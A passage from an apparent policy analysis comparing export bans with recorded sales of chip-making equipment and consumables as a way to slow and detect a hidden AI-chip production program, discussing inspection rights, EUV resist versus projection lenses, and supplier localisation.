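| Expected years of production if discovery stops it half the time | 2.85 | 3.75 |

Recorded sales are slightly better than the ban if discovery reliably ends the program, but the ban is much better if governments act on only half of their discoveries. For one scanner with the 100-watt light source from the earlier example, the difference of 0.9 years amounts to nearly 160,000 AI chips.

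This is a reasonable defence of current export policy. Without inspection rights, supplier countries could do little to stop a hidden scanner even if they knew about it, so delay is the main thing they can achieve. Under an agreement with real inspections, the same governments would have good reason to start selling some of the parts they now refuse to export, and to record each sale. They would have to make that change before Chinese suppliers could produce those parts in volume, because after that China would buy few of them abroad.

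Recorded sales suit supplies that need regular replacement better than parts that last. A projection lens can work for decades, and engineers can study it throughout that time, so one sale gives the builder lasting help and gives the monitor only one record. EUV resist expires, so selling it to a laboratory that has declared its work provides less lasting help, and the repeat orders let the monitor notice if the quantities grow. Chemists can analyse a resist too, but they can do that with a smuggled sample.

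Recorded sales would eventually stop revealing a hidden program. Tesla's Shanghai factory operated with few restrictions and trained so many local suppliers that over 95 percent of its parts are now made in China, according to a Chinese state newspaper quoted by CSIS. A careful program would also avoid any seller it knew kept records for inspectors, so the sales would be informative only while the program had nowhere else to buy.
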